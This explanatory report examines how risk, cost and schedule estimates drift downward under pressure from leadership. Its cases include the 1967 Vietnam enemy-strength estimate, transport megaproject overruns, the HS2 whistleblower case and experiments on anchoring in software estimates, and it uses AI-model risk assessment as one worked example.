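# How Risk, Cost and Schedule Estimates Are Lowered Under Organizational Pressure, and How AI Labs Could Guard Against It

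## When lowering an estimate is learning and when it is drift

Governments and companies rely on their own people to estimate what a tunnel will cost, when software will be ready, how likely a rocket is to explode, or whether a new AI model is dangerous. These people often know which answer their superiors hope for, and the estimate that decision-makers receive is often lower than the first one. Sometimes the estimators lowered it because they learned something new, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they did.

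In May 1967 the CIA told a senior State Department official that Communist forces in South Vietnam, counting part-time irregulars and political organizers, probably numbered around 500,000. The American military command in Saigon officially counted 292,000 and refused to go above 300,000. After months of argument, the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate in November. Its summary put the military force at 208,000 at most and gave no number for the irregulars. The Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across the whole country, stunned Washington less than three months later. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's own history of the dispute, attributes the low figures mainly to the command's need to keep showing progress in the war.

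In this report, an estimate is a stated judgement of an unknown quantity, such as a probability, a cost, a date, or a rating like "low". Downward drift is the lowering of an estimate toward what leadership wants, beyond what new evidence justifies. The size of the drop doesn't show whether drift occurred, because new evidence can justify a large one. Drift can also occur without anyone altering a number. Much of the reduction in 1967 came from a decision about whom to count.

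### Why a figure comes down, or starts too low

Lowering an estimate is learning when new evidence justifies it. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and automated systems soon gave it a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That chance peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025. Telescope observations the next day halved it, and within a week it was 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). A 2,800-fold reduction in seven days would look suspicious in a company's risk file, but here anyone could point to the observations that ruled out the dangerous orbits. Experts had also said beforehand that the number would probably fall. Before the drop, CBS News quoted an ESA expert, Moissl, who called a fall to zero "the expected case". As observations shrink the region where an asteroid might pass, Earth at first takes up a larger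 share of that region, and then usually falls outside it.

People also make honest mistakes on the optimistic side. The best-known is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did. An optimistic estimate is too low from the start and tends to rise later as costs come in.

Strategic understatement means deliberately giving a low figure to win approval. For example, a promoter might privately expect a bridge to cost 900 million but write 600 million because the bridge would not be approved at the true figure. An optimist's paperwork may look exactly the same, with a low first figure and a later overrun. Researchers have long argued about the difference because it lies in what the promoter believed.

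Estimators may accommodate a superior even when they have no project to sell. The boss has made clear which answer is acceptable, and they give way, perhaps by changing the number, dropping a category from the count, or no longer arguing. Colonel Gaines Hawkins ran the section that counted enemy forces for the Saigon command. According to the CIA analyst George Allen, Hawkins admitted in July 1967 that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000, but said "our hands are tied; this is a command position".

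Accommodation is the clearest form of downward drift. Strategic understatement is also drift when somebody reached it by lowering an earlier estimate, even a private one. Honest optimism alone doesn't count, though a leader's hopes can contribute to drift.

### Selection: how honest estimates produce a low winner

A figure can also be too low because of how somebody chose it, even when nobody has shaded it. Suppose a job will cost 100 whoever does it. Three contractors each make an honest, independent estimate, which is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120, and bid that amount. Each contractor is right on average, but the client takes the lowest bid. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of bids, the lowest is 80 in 19, 100 in 7 and 120 in only one. The average winning bid is therefore 86.7, although the job still costs 100. With five contractors, the average drops to 82.7.

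Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general version in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the best-looking one should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They recommend adjusting the estimates before choosing, using Bayesian methods (rules for combining new evidence with prior beliefs). These methods pull each estimate toward what is typical for such options, and pull noisier estimates more strongly. In the example, where the true cost never varies, the right correction would move every bid to 100.

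The effect can be large. In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) took 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's national transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values. They then added random, unbiased errors and selected the 100 projects that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 (very roughly, typical misses of 30%), the selected projects ran about 15% over cost on average. At 0.5, the overrun was around 30%. The 21 studies they cite found average overruns of between 0% and 50% in real projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau were responding to Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher of large projects who had argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, so lopsided ones must come from deliberate misrepresentation. The simulation shows that this inference fails, because selection can turn unbiased errors into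 average overruns, but as they point out, it does not show that promoters are honest.

In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen describes inviting 35 companies to make fixed-price bids for the same software project and then hiring four of them. The three companies chosen wholly or partly on price overran their cost estimates by 130% to 174%. The one chosen mainly for competence overran by 15%, and had bid more than seven times as much as the company chosen wholly on price. Four projects is very few, and the overruns did not come only from selecting low bids among unbiased bidders. Companies with relevant experience bid about 60% higher on average, so some of the low bids probably came from not understanding the job.

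Selection explains why a chosen figure turns out too low, but not why one analyst's figure for one project drops between March and June. It can still operate inside an organization. If a manager commissions three risk analyses and sends the most reassuring one to senior management, the organization's estimate has drifted even though each analyst was honest.

### The average revision of an honest estimate

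There is a formal way to separate learning from drift. An honest estimate equals the expected value of its own later revision. In symbols, if pₜ is today's probability and pₜ₊₁ is the next one, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | p₀, …, pₜ] = pₜ

where E means the average over everything that might happen next, given the estimates so far. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The reason for it is simple. An estimator who expects to be at 7% next month, on average, already has grounds for saying 7% today. So the upward and downward revisions, weighted by their size and probability, should cancel out.

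They need not be equally frequent. Suppose staff think a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 80 of them. The other 920 pass, including the 20 dangerous ones it misses. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.2%.

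| Test result | Probability | New estimate | Change (points) | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8% | 100% | +90 | +7.2 |
| No alarm | 92% | 2.2% | −7.8 | −7.2 |

The average is still 10%, even though the estimate falls 92 times out of 100. A critic who finds in the files that the risk figure "nearly always came down after testing" has therefore found nothing wrong. If honest staff faced this situation repeatedly, the probability of an unbroken run of falls would drop below 5% only after 36 assessments, which would take nine years at four a year.

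Now suppose that staff accept every pass but dispute every alarm, finding fault with the test and settling on an estimate of 50% when it should be 100%. The average estimate per model after testing is then 6%, which is four percentage points too low. In 92 cases out of 100, the organization's files would be identical to those of an honest organization. All of the drift is in the other eight, where the test raised an alarm, so an auditor with limited time should start with those.

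*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a starker example. A politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, and the chance of a gaffe is tiny on any given day but 50% over the whole campaign. After each day without a gaffe, an honest observer slightly lowers the estimated risk of defeat. Half the time no gaffe comes, and the estimate falls from 50% to zero without an upward revision. In a 100-day campaign, that makes 100 consecutive reductions, all of them correct. In the other half of cases, the estimate jumps to 100% in a day.

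The same rule limits how likely an honest estimate is to rise a lot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI risk in 2023, notes that someone who puts a danger at 1% should think there is less than a 50% chance that they will ever put it at 2%, and less than a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 10%. Otherwise the average of their later estimates would be above 1%. Carlsmith also argues that the direction of a revision can be predictable even when the average revision is zero. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to worry less as evidence comes in, and if they keep getting more worried, their starting estimate was probably wrong.

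Running the test on real estimates is harder. Augenblick and Rabin's main statistic compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much certainty the person gains, and it detects a pull toward 50%. Among more than 3,000 forecasters of geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty warranted. Such excess movement is a different fault from sliding toward a wanted answer. For beliefs with a known favourite, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a variant in a footnote, which amounts to multiplying each revision by the distance between the current estimate and the wanted figure, then averaging the results. The average should be zero for an honest estimator. To use this variant, the analyst must know the wanted figure.

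A failed test does not prove pressure either. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available when it is made, so past revisions should not help predict the next one. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation, meaning that cuts tended to follow cuts and increases tended to follow increases. An earlier study of about 1,200 forecast adjustments (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) suggests that this happens because forecasters absorb news slowly, in a pattern that fits a dislike of large, sudden changes. A forecaster who spreads one piece of good news over four quarterly updates will cut the estimate four times in a row, even without pressure from management.

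Caution at the start has a similar effect. If staff start every assessment at a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, but only 2% of the models are, their revisions will average well below zero. Even a large set of revisions that averages below zero shows only that either the first estimates or the later ones were wrong.

### What to ask about a single case

Most organizations have no large set of comparable estimates, only one disputed figure. What remains is to check whether the figure fell without evidence, and that depends on the record. Each of the cases in the coming sections faces the same questions:

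- What was the first figure?
- Which answer did leadership want, and how did the estimators know?
- What was the final figure?
- What evidence arrived in between?
- What happened afterwards?

These questions can be answered unusually fully for the Vietnam estimate. The first figure was about 500,000 and the last was at most 208,000, although they did not count the same people. Robert Komer ran the pacification program under the American commander, General Westmoreland. He indicated which answer was wanted when he told the CIA's negotiator, George Carver, over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because a higher one would leak and cause a public disaster. Allen is the source for that remark too.

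The evidence in between mostly pointed the other way. After conceding in Saigon, Carver himself wrote that reports kept coming in of irregulars taking part in combat. The command's officers argued that nobody could reliably count part-time forces and that they mattered little, and the head of the CIA's own analysis branch called the evidence for the higher total "spongy". But uncertainty about a number is a reason to give a wide range, and the November estimate instead left the uncertain part out of its total.

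This account may be biased, because it is a CIA history of an argument the CIA lost, and Allen was on the losing side. But Allen is not the only source for the central admission. Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, the command's former intelligence chief, both testified in a 1984 libel trial that they had known the ceiling was political.

The outcome may not settle whether lowering an estimate was learning or drift. The Tet Offensive made the low estimates of enemy strength look absurd, but Carver still defended them as "essentially in the right ball park", arguing that the attackers could not follow up and so must have lacked the numbers. Probabilities are even harder to judge by the outcome. If an organization puts the risk of a disaster at 2% and the disaster happens, it may have been honest and unlucky. If nothing happens, the honest figure may still have been 20%.

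## Project forecasts: honest optimism or strategic understatement

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, which they wrote for the American military's research agency in 1977 and published as a paper in 1979. They pointed out that a forecaster can use two kinds of information. One is about the project's steps, who will do them and how long each should take. The other is about how long a reference class of similar projects took.

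Someone planning a new kitchen might allow two days for demolition, a week for plumbing and wiring, and a week for cabinets, for a total of 16 days. If they instead asked three neighbours how long their kitchens took, the neighbours would probably give longer times, because those times include delays from problems the planner didn't think of, such as the wrong cabinets being delivered.

### Students under no pressure

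Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would hand in their honours thesis. On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days away. They predicted 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, but took 55.5. Only 30% finished by their own best guess, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still had no thesis when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later, so the real delays were longer.

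Students who guessed later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the guesses roughly predicted the order in which students finished, even though the dates were systematically off.

The interviewer asked these students for an accurate date, and no superior was pressing them for an early one. They might still have wanted to look diligent, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 104 students and everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The researchers told some students that they would compare the predictions with the results, and told the others only that the study was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic. On average, the students expected their schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They were on average 74% confident that they would finish schoolwork by the dates they predicted, but they did so only 37% of the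 time.

In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish. Plans for finishing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3%, and past problems 1%. When the researchers asked, most could remember missing a target. But they attributed their own lateness to more temporary and specific causes than a friend's, which made it easier to believe that this time would be different.

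The fourth experiment tested whether remembering past assignments helps people predict when they will finish a new one. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described when they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before the deadline. A third group also worked out the date they would finish if they kept to that habit, and wrote a plausible story of how it might happen.

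| Before predicting, students | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Met their own date | Average miss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no detectable difference on its own. The bias disappeared only when students connected the past to the task in front of them. Even then, their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some were now too high and others too low. That is little help to one student, but a ministry with 200 projects could expect some of its overruns and savings to cancel out.

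### The 258 projects

Unlike these students, a railway's promoter can benefit from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They used the estimate available when the authorities decided to build, and adjusted for inflation. The final cost exceeded that estimate in 86% of the projects.

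| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Forecasters also did not seem to improve over time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in cost underestimation across the 111 projects for which they knew the year of the decision to build. They concluded that underestimation was about as large as it had been 70 years before.

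They argued from this by elimination. If poor data and the difficulty of prediction caused the errors, the errors should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve. Sincere optimism would explain why they are one-sided, but people learn from experience, so a whole profession is unlikely to have stayed sincerely overoptimistic for 70 years. The remaining explanation was incentives. Engineers and contractors earn money only if a project goes ahead, American cities compete for limited federal transit money, and the penalties for overoptimism are usually small. They concluded that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", though later in the article they say that they do not claim "final proof".

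The caution was justified, because each step of the elimination is flawed. Selecting projects by their estimates can make honest errors one-sided, as Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation showed. Selection could also explain the lack of improvement, because it produces overruns as long as estimates stay noisy and governments keep choosing by them, whatever individual forecasters have learned. And failing to find a trend in 111 projects with widely scattered results does not show that there was none.

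The student experiments, published eight years earlier, count against the claim about learning. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet similar students kept predicting early dates. Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. An engineer who blames each overrun on a one-off cause, such as a strike or bad ground, can stay sincerely optimistic for a whole career.

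Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the Channel tunnel as an example of deception. In the 1987 prospectus, the directors told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeat *The Economist*'s objection that the directors had presented the best possible outcome as if it were the average one. That may well have been deliberate, but the thesis students did much the same with nothing to sell. Their best guess was 33.9 days, much closer to the 27.4 days they gave for everything going as well as it possibly could than to the 55.5 days they needed.

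Even the difference between roads and rail is ambiguous, because two explanations predict smaller overruns for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that road estimates are better because most American highway money is distributed by formula, so state officials don't have to compete for it and want accurate figures. But without competition, projects are also less likely to be chosen because their estimates happened to be too low, which would reduce overruns even if every estimate were honest.

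### What forecasters told Wachs

In the 1980s, Martin Wachs, an American scholar of transport planning, asked officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects about their forecasts. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, planners, engineers and economists told him in case after case that they had had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors, whether or not they could justify the numbers on technical grounds. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering a project's cost estimates and raising its passenger forecasts for a local elected official who wanted the project to start.

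That planner's story is a complete example of downward drift. An official wanted a different figure from the first one, and the planner supplied it although no new evidence had come in. The story is much better evidence than any overrun, because people rarely confess to something like this without reason. But it is also thin evidence, since Wachs had few cases, all from one field in one country, and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Wachs's guess that the practice is "nearly universal" went well beyond those cases.

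Some forecasters told Wachs that they kept estimates low to save taxpayers' money, since a generous budget encourages contractors to spend it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that a falsely low estimate can get a bad project built, or get it built in place of a better one. The motive still matters to anyone trying to detect downward drift in estimates, because forecasters who believe they are saving public money won't show signs of guilt.

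Wachs also learned about a stage that the overrun figures leave out. An overrun is the difference between the estimate at the decision to build and the final cost. Drift would have happened earlier, between the forecaster's first figure and the one the decision-makers saw. Flyvbjerg's 258 measurements all start from the later figure, so they don't record that change separately.

### Where to start counting

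Suppose a city council approves a tram line at 500 million, signs contracts for 650 million a few years later, and ends up paying 700 million. The overrun is 40% measured from the approval and 8% measured from the contracts. Researchers can therefore disagree widely about the size of overruns even when they agree on what was paid.

Peter Love of Curtin University in Australia and the construction researcher Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute both Flyvbjerg's baseline and his explanation. They argue that projects change between approval and completion, and that much of an overrun comes from building something different from what the authorities approved. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), a literature review, describes Love as more cautious about blaming people's behaviour. Love also criticizes researchers for studying the causes of overruns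 one at a time and neglecting how they interact.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered both objections in 2002. They defended their baseline by saying that they wanted to know whether decision-makers had good information, and that later estimates came too late to inform the decision. Their baseline seems right for that question, but someone who wants to know how well a contractor controlled costs should start from the contract.

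Flyvbjerg and colleagues give a weaker answer on scope. On the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, the builders added safer level crossings, better sidewalks and new fences at substantial cost. A promoter would say that this was now a different and safer railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave such things out at first, knowing that they will have to add them once the project is secure. They cite their own work and Wachs's as evidence, but they also use the overruns to support Wachs, so the argument is partly circular. Settling the Blue Line case would require knowing whether the planners expected to need the fences when they left them out.

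The dispute sharpened in 2018, when Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors answered Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, which treats scope changes as a symptom and biased planning as the root cause. A second reply followed in 2019, and Flyvbjerg still cited both replies in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), written with Dirk Bester. By 2018, Flyvbjerg's side no longer explained overruns by lying alone. The 2018 literature review describes their position as combining deception with the planning fallacy and unjustified optimism, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues had rejected optimism as a primary cause in 2002.

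Both sides agree that the overruns are real, and people who approve railways should expect them. But we can't tell from the overruns how many forecasters were sincere. That takes evidence from inside a project, which usually becomes public only when someone has a dispute with their employer.

### HS2: what staff alleged and what HS2 admitted

HS2 is a high-speed railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The British government cancelled the planned sections north of Birmingham in October 2023. The 2020 budget for the London to Birmingham section was £44.6 billion. By November 2023 HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the railway, expected it to cost between £49 billion and £56.6 billion. The transport department used the same data but published a lower range of £45 billion to £54 billion. A senior official, Alan Over, told MPs that the department thought it could reduce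 some risks further than the company expected, according to the transcript of the Public Accounts Committee's *HS2 and Euston* (2023).

The projected construction cost has since risen to as much as £102.7 billion, with completion between 2040 and 2043, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026). The 2023 ranges were in 2019 prices, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

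Such a rise does not show that anyone hid costs. Sir Jon Thompson, then HS2's executive chair, told the committee in 2023 that 89% of the increase up to then came from the main construction contracts. A contractor that spent double the agreed sum would lose only 1% of its fee. Dame Bernadette Kelly, the department's top civil servant, said the construction firms had at first produced "very conservative estimates" because they thought they were carrying too much of the risk, and that the government then changed the terms. Estimators who expect to pay for an overrun themselves have good reason to give high estimates.

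Several former staff say that managers suppressed costs. Doug Thornton, who ran the land and property department, and Andrew Bruce, head of planning and performance, told *The Sunday Times* that they had come under pressure to play down cost problems. Thornton also said that HS2 sacked him 11 minutes after he filed a formal grievance, according to City AM's *HS2* (November 2023). Some documents support their doubts about the property budget. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021) reports that the consultancy Deloitte warned that HS2's estimate was "a model and not actual individual property cost estimates" and might undervalue properties. PwC had reached similar conclusions in March 2015. These reviews show that the estimate was poor, but not that anyone deliberately understated it.

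Thompson told MPs that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had looked into Thornton's and Bruce's allegations in 2018 and found no major issues. He said "We completely refute those allegations" and called the newspaper's report poor journalism.

Stephen Cresswell's case is better documented. Cresswell was a risk specialist working on cost forecasts for Phase 2A, the planned stretch from Birmingham to Crewe. In November 2021 he sent colleagues a set of scenarios showing how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. By his account, a manager replied that the team should disregard two of the scenarios because they raised the cost significantly. Cresswell refused because he believed this would misrepresent the project to keep its funding. His account and extracts from his messages are in the papers attached to the Employment Tribunal's *Cresswell v HS2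 Limited* (2024).

The email is fairly mild. The cost of moving pipes and cables had recently exceeded the range HS2 had allowed for, and Cresswell wrote that whether to keep the two scenarios depended on whether this was "part of a systemic issue or a one off (or something in between)". Waterloo's students had faced the same question when explaining their late essays, and they tended to treat the lateness as a one-off.

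Cresswell went further in a March 2022 memo, writing that his professional view of Phase 2A was "very different to the HS2 documented position" and that its costs would very likely exceed the available funding. He objected, among other things, to HS2's analysis of the earthworks, which allowed for them to cost between £209 million less and £348 million more than planned. He thought a 30% saving on such large items was highly optimistic or implausible, and expected a proper investigation to reduce that saving to 5% or 10%.

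An assumption like this can change a forecast substantially even if the headline number stays the same. Suppose the £209 million is the 30% saving, and every value between the two ends of the range is equally likely. The average is then an extra cost of about £70 million for this one item. If the largest possible saving is only 10%, or £70 million, the average extra cost doubles to about £139 million. Cresswell did allow for innocent causes, including tight deadlines and different people handling different parts of the analysis.

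In April 2022 he told two HS2 staff that the company had understated the costs, that he believed this was fraud, and that he expected to lose his position over the memo. HS2 passed him over for two risk roles that July, and his contract ended on 30 September.

He took the company to an employment tribunal, and the case ended mostly by agreement. In July 2024 HS2 admitted that Cresswell had made protected disclosures (whistleblowing that the law protects), and that it had passed him over and terminated his contract because of them. He dropped a further complaint about a job in November 2022 and his claims against two other companies. In May 2025 the tribunal awarded him £319,070.95 before tax and £10,422 in legal costs. The parties had agreed some of these sums (Employment Tribunal, *Stephen Cresswell v HS2 Limited*, 2025).

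HS2's admission is about how it treated Cresswell. A disclosure can qualify for protection even if the worker was mistaken, as long as they reasonably believed it tended to show wrongdoing. The tribunal made no finding on whether HS2 had understated its costs. City AM's *HS2 regrets failure to protect key whistleblower who raised cost concerns* reports that the company called its failure to protect Cresswell "regrettable", but did not accept his allegations about cost estimates and denied any related crime.

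Auditors have not publicly settled the matter either. Thompson said in 2023 that the government's internal auditors had reviewed Cresswell's concerns and made no recommendation suggesting that HS2 had got its figures wrong. The National Audit Office (NAO) later examined whistleblowing at HS2 and sent the company a letter with recommendations. The NAO's *FOI 1788* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the letter was 1,402 words long and used the word "fraud" eight times, but it did not disclose the recommendations.

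MPs have been harsher about the project as a whole. According to a UK Parliament transcript of a later hearing, the committee told officials that HS2 and the department had described costs as under control "when they were clearly not". Kelly conceded that the London to Birmingham section had no agreed estimate, and called that unacceptable.

The tribunal papers contain neither HS2's total for Phase 2A nor the total Cresswell thought was right, so an outsider cannot tell how far apart they were. The usual check, comparing the forecast with the final cost, is impossible because the government cancelled Phase 2A before it was built.

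## Software estimates when the wanted number is known

Software researchers can measure how much a wanted number changes an estimate. They give many estimators the same specification, change only the information about the client's hopes, and compare the answers. The difference shows the effect of the wanted number, and nobody has to work out what any single estimator believed. Railway estimates can't be tested this way because nobody can plan the same railway twice, once for managers who want a low figure and once for managers who don't.

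### How far software projects overrun

Software projects usually overrun, though by less than people often say. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60% to 80% of projects run over budget or finish late, and the average overrun in cost or effort is probably between 30% and 40%. The average Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for transport projects was only slightly lower, at 28%.

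A much higher figure, 89%, comes from the 1994 *Chaos Report* by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Moløkken and Jørgensen give two reasons to doubt it. Standish refused to explain how it had chosen its respondents, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that did better than planned, so respondents had to enter them as "less than 20% overrun". If so, Standish counted some savings as overruns.

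The other surveys have weaknesses too. None used a random sample, and most relied on questionnaires that managers filled in about their own projects. They may play down their overruns, so the true average could be above 40%. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) also warned that poor methods may have affected some earlier results on the accuracy of estimates, and found that effort overruns seem to be smaller when teams build software in flexible, repeated steps than when they finish each stage before starting the next.

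Surveys like these can't tell us how much of an overrun began with somebody's wish for a low estimate. Experiments can get closer.

### What a client's number does to an estimate

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment with software professionals at an estimation seminar. The experiment appears to be one he published with Dag Sjøberg in 2004. All the participants estimated the effort for the same system. Some read that the customer thought 1,000 work-hours was reasonable, others read that he thought 50 was, and a control group read nothing about his view. The first two groups also read that the customer knew very little about the work involved, and that they should not let his expectations affect their estimates.

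A similar experiment used 800 hours, 40 hours and an absurd 4 hours, again with an instruction to disregard the number.

For a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Jorge Aranda asked 23 people how many months it would take to deliver a trade statistics system. Only five worked in the software industry, and the rest were graduate students in computer science. The background documents quoted a manager at the client who admitted he had no experience with software projects. In one version of the documents he guessed 2 months, in another he guessed 20, and in the third he gave no number.

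| Estimators | Client's number | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals at the seminar (average) | none | 456 hours |
| | 50 hours | 99 hours |
| | 1,000 hours | 555 hours |
| Professionals in the similar experiment (median) | none | 160 hours |
| | 4 hours | 60 hours |
| | 40 hours | 100 hours |
| | 800 hours | 300 hours |
| Students and professionals in Toronto (average) | none | 8.3 months |
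| | 2 months | 6.8 months |
| | 20 months | 17.4 months |

Psychologists call such a number an anchor because seeing it pulls people's later judgement toward it. At the seminar, the low anchor pulled the average estimate 88% of the way from the control group's figure to the customer's, while the high anchor pulled it 18% of the way. The instruction to ignore the customer gave little protection. Yet most of the professionals said the number had not influenced them at all, and none thought it had influenced them much. Nobody could have mistaken the 4-hour anchor for a serious guess, but it still produced the lowest estimates in its experiment.

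In the Toronto study, the high anchor roughly doubled the estimates, but the difference between the 2-month group and the control group was small enough to be chance. Aranda suggests that this may be because there were too few participants, 2 months was not low enough, or people are optimistic even without prompting. The thesis is therefore good evidence that a client's number can raise an estimate, but weak evidence that it can lower one, which is the effect this report is about. The questionnaire did not ask participants whether the manager's guess had influenced them.

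Participants in Toronto also said how far off their estimates might be, on average 26% either way. That was not enough to undo the anchor. The top of the range averaged 8.7 months among people who had seen 2 months, which was still below the 12.8-month average for the bottom of the range among people who had seen 20 months. A manager who asks for a range instead of a single figure may therefore get a range around the wrong number.

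Psychologists still disagree about why anchors work. Estimators may start from the number and adjust too little. The number may bring to mind tasks of that size, so that "50 hours" makes people think of quick solutions. Or estimators may treat the number as a hint, since clients usually have a reason for mentioning one. This is sensible when the person giving the hint knows something about the work, and an experienced project leader's "about ten hours" may well improve an estimate.

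### Forty-six companies that thought it was a real job

Seminar participants spend little time on an estimate and have no client. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) tested whether the effect holds under ordinary working conditions. They paid 46 outsourcing companies in Eastern Europe and Asia to estimate the same five projects. The companies did not know they were in an experiment. According to Jørgensen's slides, they received about $1,500 each on average and planned to spend 40 to 200 hours on the estimates. The researchers accepted only people with experience of similar projects.

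The researchers randomly gave each company either the original specifications or altered ones. The slides report three of the changes:

| Change to the specification | Median, altered | Median, original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours | −11% |
| Client's preliminary budget, worth about 100 hours | 724 hours | 956 hours | −24% |
| Client expects launch within three weeks | 142 hours | 214 hours | −34% |

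The specification that mentioned the budget also said that the client had set it without knowing what the work would cost, and would extend it if necessary. The 24% drop is much smaller than the one in the seminar, where a low number cut the average estimate by 78%. It could still make a project fail, but it may be partly due to chance. The 2008 slides called the budget effect significant, but the 2011 article says that only the short schedule produced a large, statistically significant fall. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviewed the article and noted that most effects were considerably weaker than in earlier laboratory studies, including his own.

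The schedule result is odd because a rush should, if anything, increase the hours a project needs, since more people have to work at once and spend time coordinating. Jørgensen suggests wishful thinking as an explanation. Alternatively, the companies may have taken the three weeks as a sign that the client would be content with something simple. That would be a reasonable inference, but the client's estimate would still be too low for the system in the specification.

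These results fit a distinction in Jørgensen and Grimstad's *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*. Totally irrelevant information, such as the length of a document, seems to do little harm when experienced people take their time. Information that matters for the work but misleads about the effort, such as a deadline, can do much more harm. A deadline or budget from senior management is of this second kind, and staff can't simply ignore it because they need it to plan.

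The companies also knew they would not be invited to build the systems, so a low estimate could not win them a contract. The experiment therefore left out commercial pressure, which might push real bidders' estimates lower.

### Does it help to know about the bias?

Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested a two- to three-hour workshop on biases, including anchoring, with professional developers from 15 companies in seven countries. Some of the developers attended the workshop first. The researchers then asked each developer either whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project or whether they had written fewer than 200. Each developer then estimated how many lines per hour they had actually written.

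Among the 272 developers in the main comparison, those who had not attended the workshop gave a median answer of 100 lines after the question about 200, and 10 lines after the question about 1. For those who had attended, the medians were 30 and 10. The workshop therefore reduced the gap between the medians from 90 lines to 20.

The improvement was a reduction in optimism, since a developer who believes 100 lines an hour is realistic will promise software too early. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because the workshop ended just before the question, when the lesson was still fresh in the developers' minds. The researchers also didn't assign developers to the workshop at random. They compared attendees with people from an earlier experiment, often at different companies, which may explain some of the difference.

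Jørgensen and Grimstad concluded in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort* that the only really effective protection is for estimators not to see the client's budget or similar figures. Jørgensen turned this into a procedure. Someone other than the estimators removes the misleading material from the specification, and anyone who knows the desired outcome stays out of the estimating. If the estimate exceeds the client's budget, the client must accept fewer functions or a simpler design, and nobody may simply lower the estimate.

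Evidence from outside software suggests that a number can sway estimates even when it comes from an AI system rather than a client or a boss. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology experiment published in 2026, participants moved their own assessments toward an AI-generated figure, whether it would improve their answer or make it worse. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

A question can have a similar effect. Science Norway reported on an older doctoral thesis which found that people often give unrealistic estimates when a boss or customer hints at how long a job might take, whether the hint is too high or too low. The wording of the question also makes a big difference. Asking "could this take a thousand hours?" shifts the estimate, even if the manager only wants reassurance.

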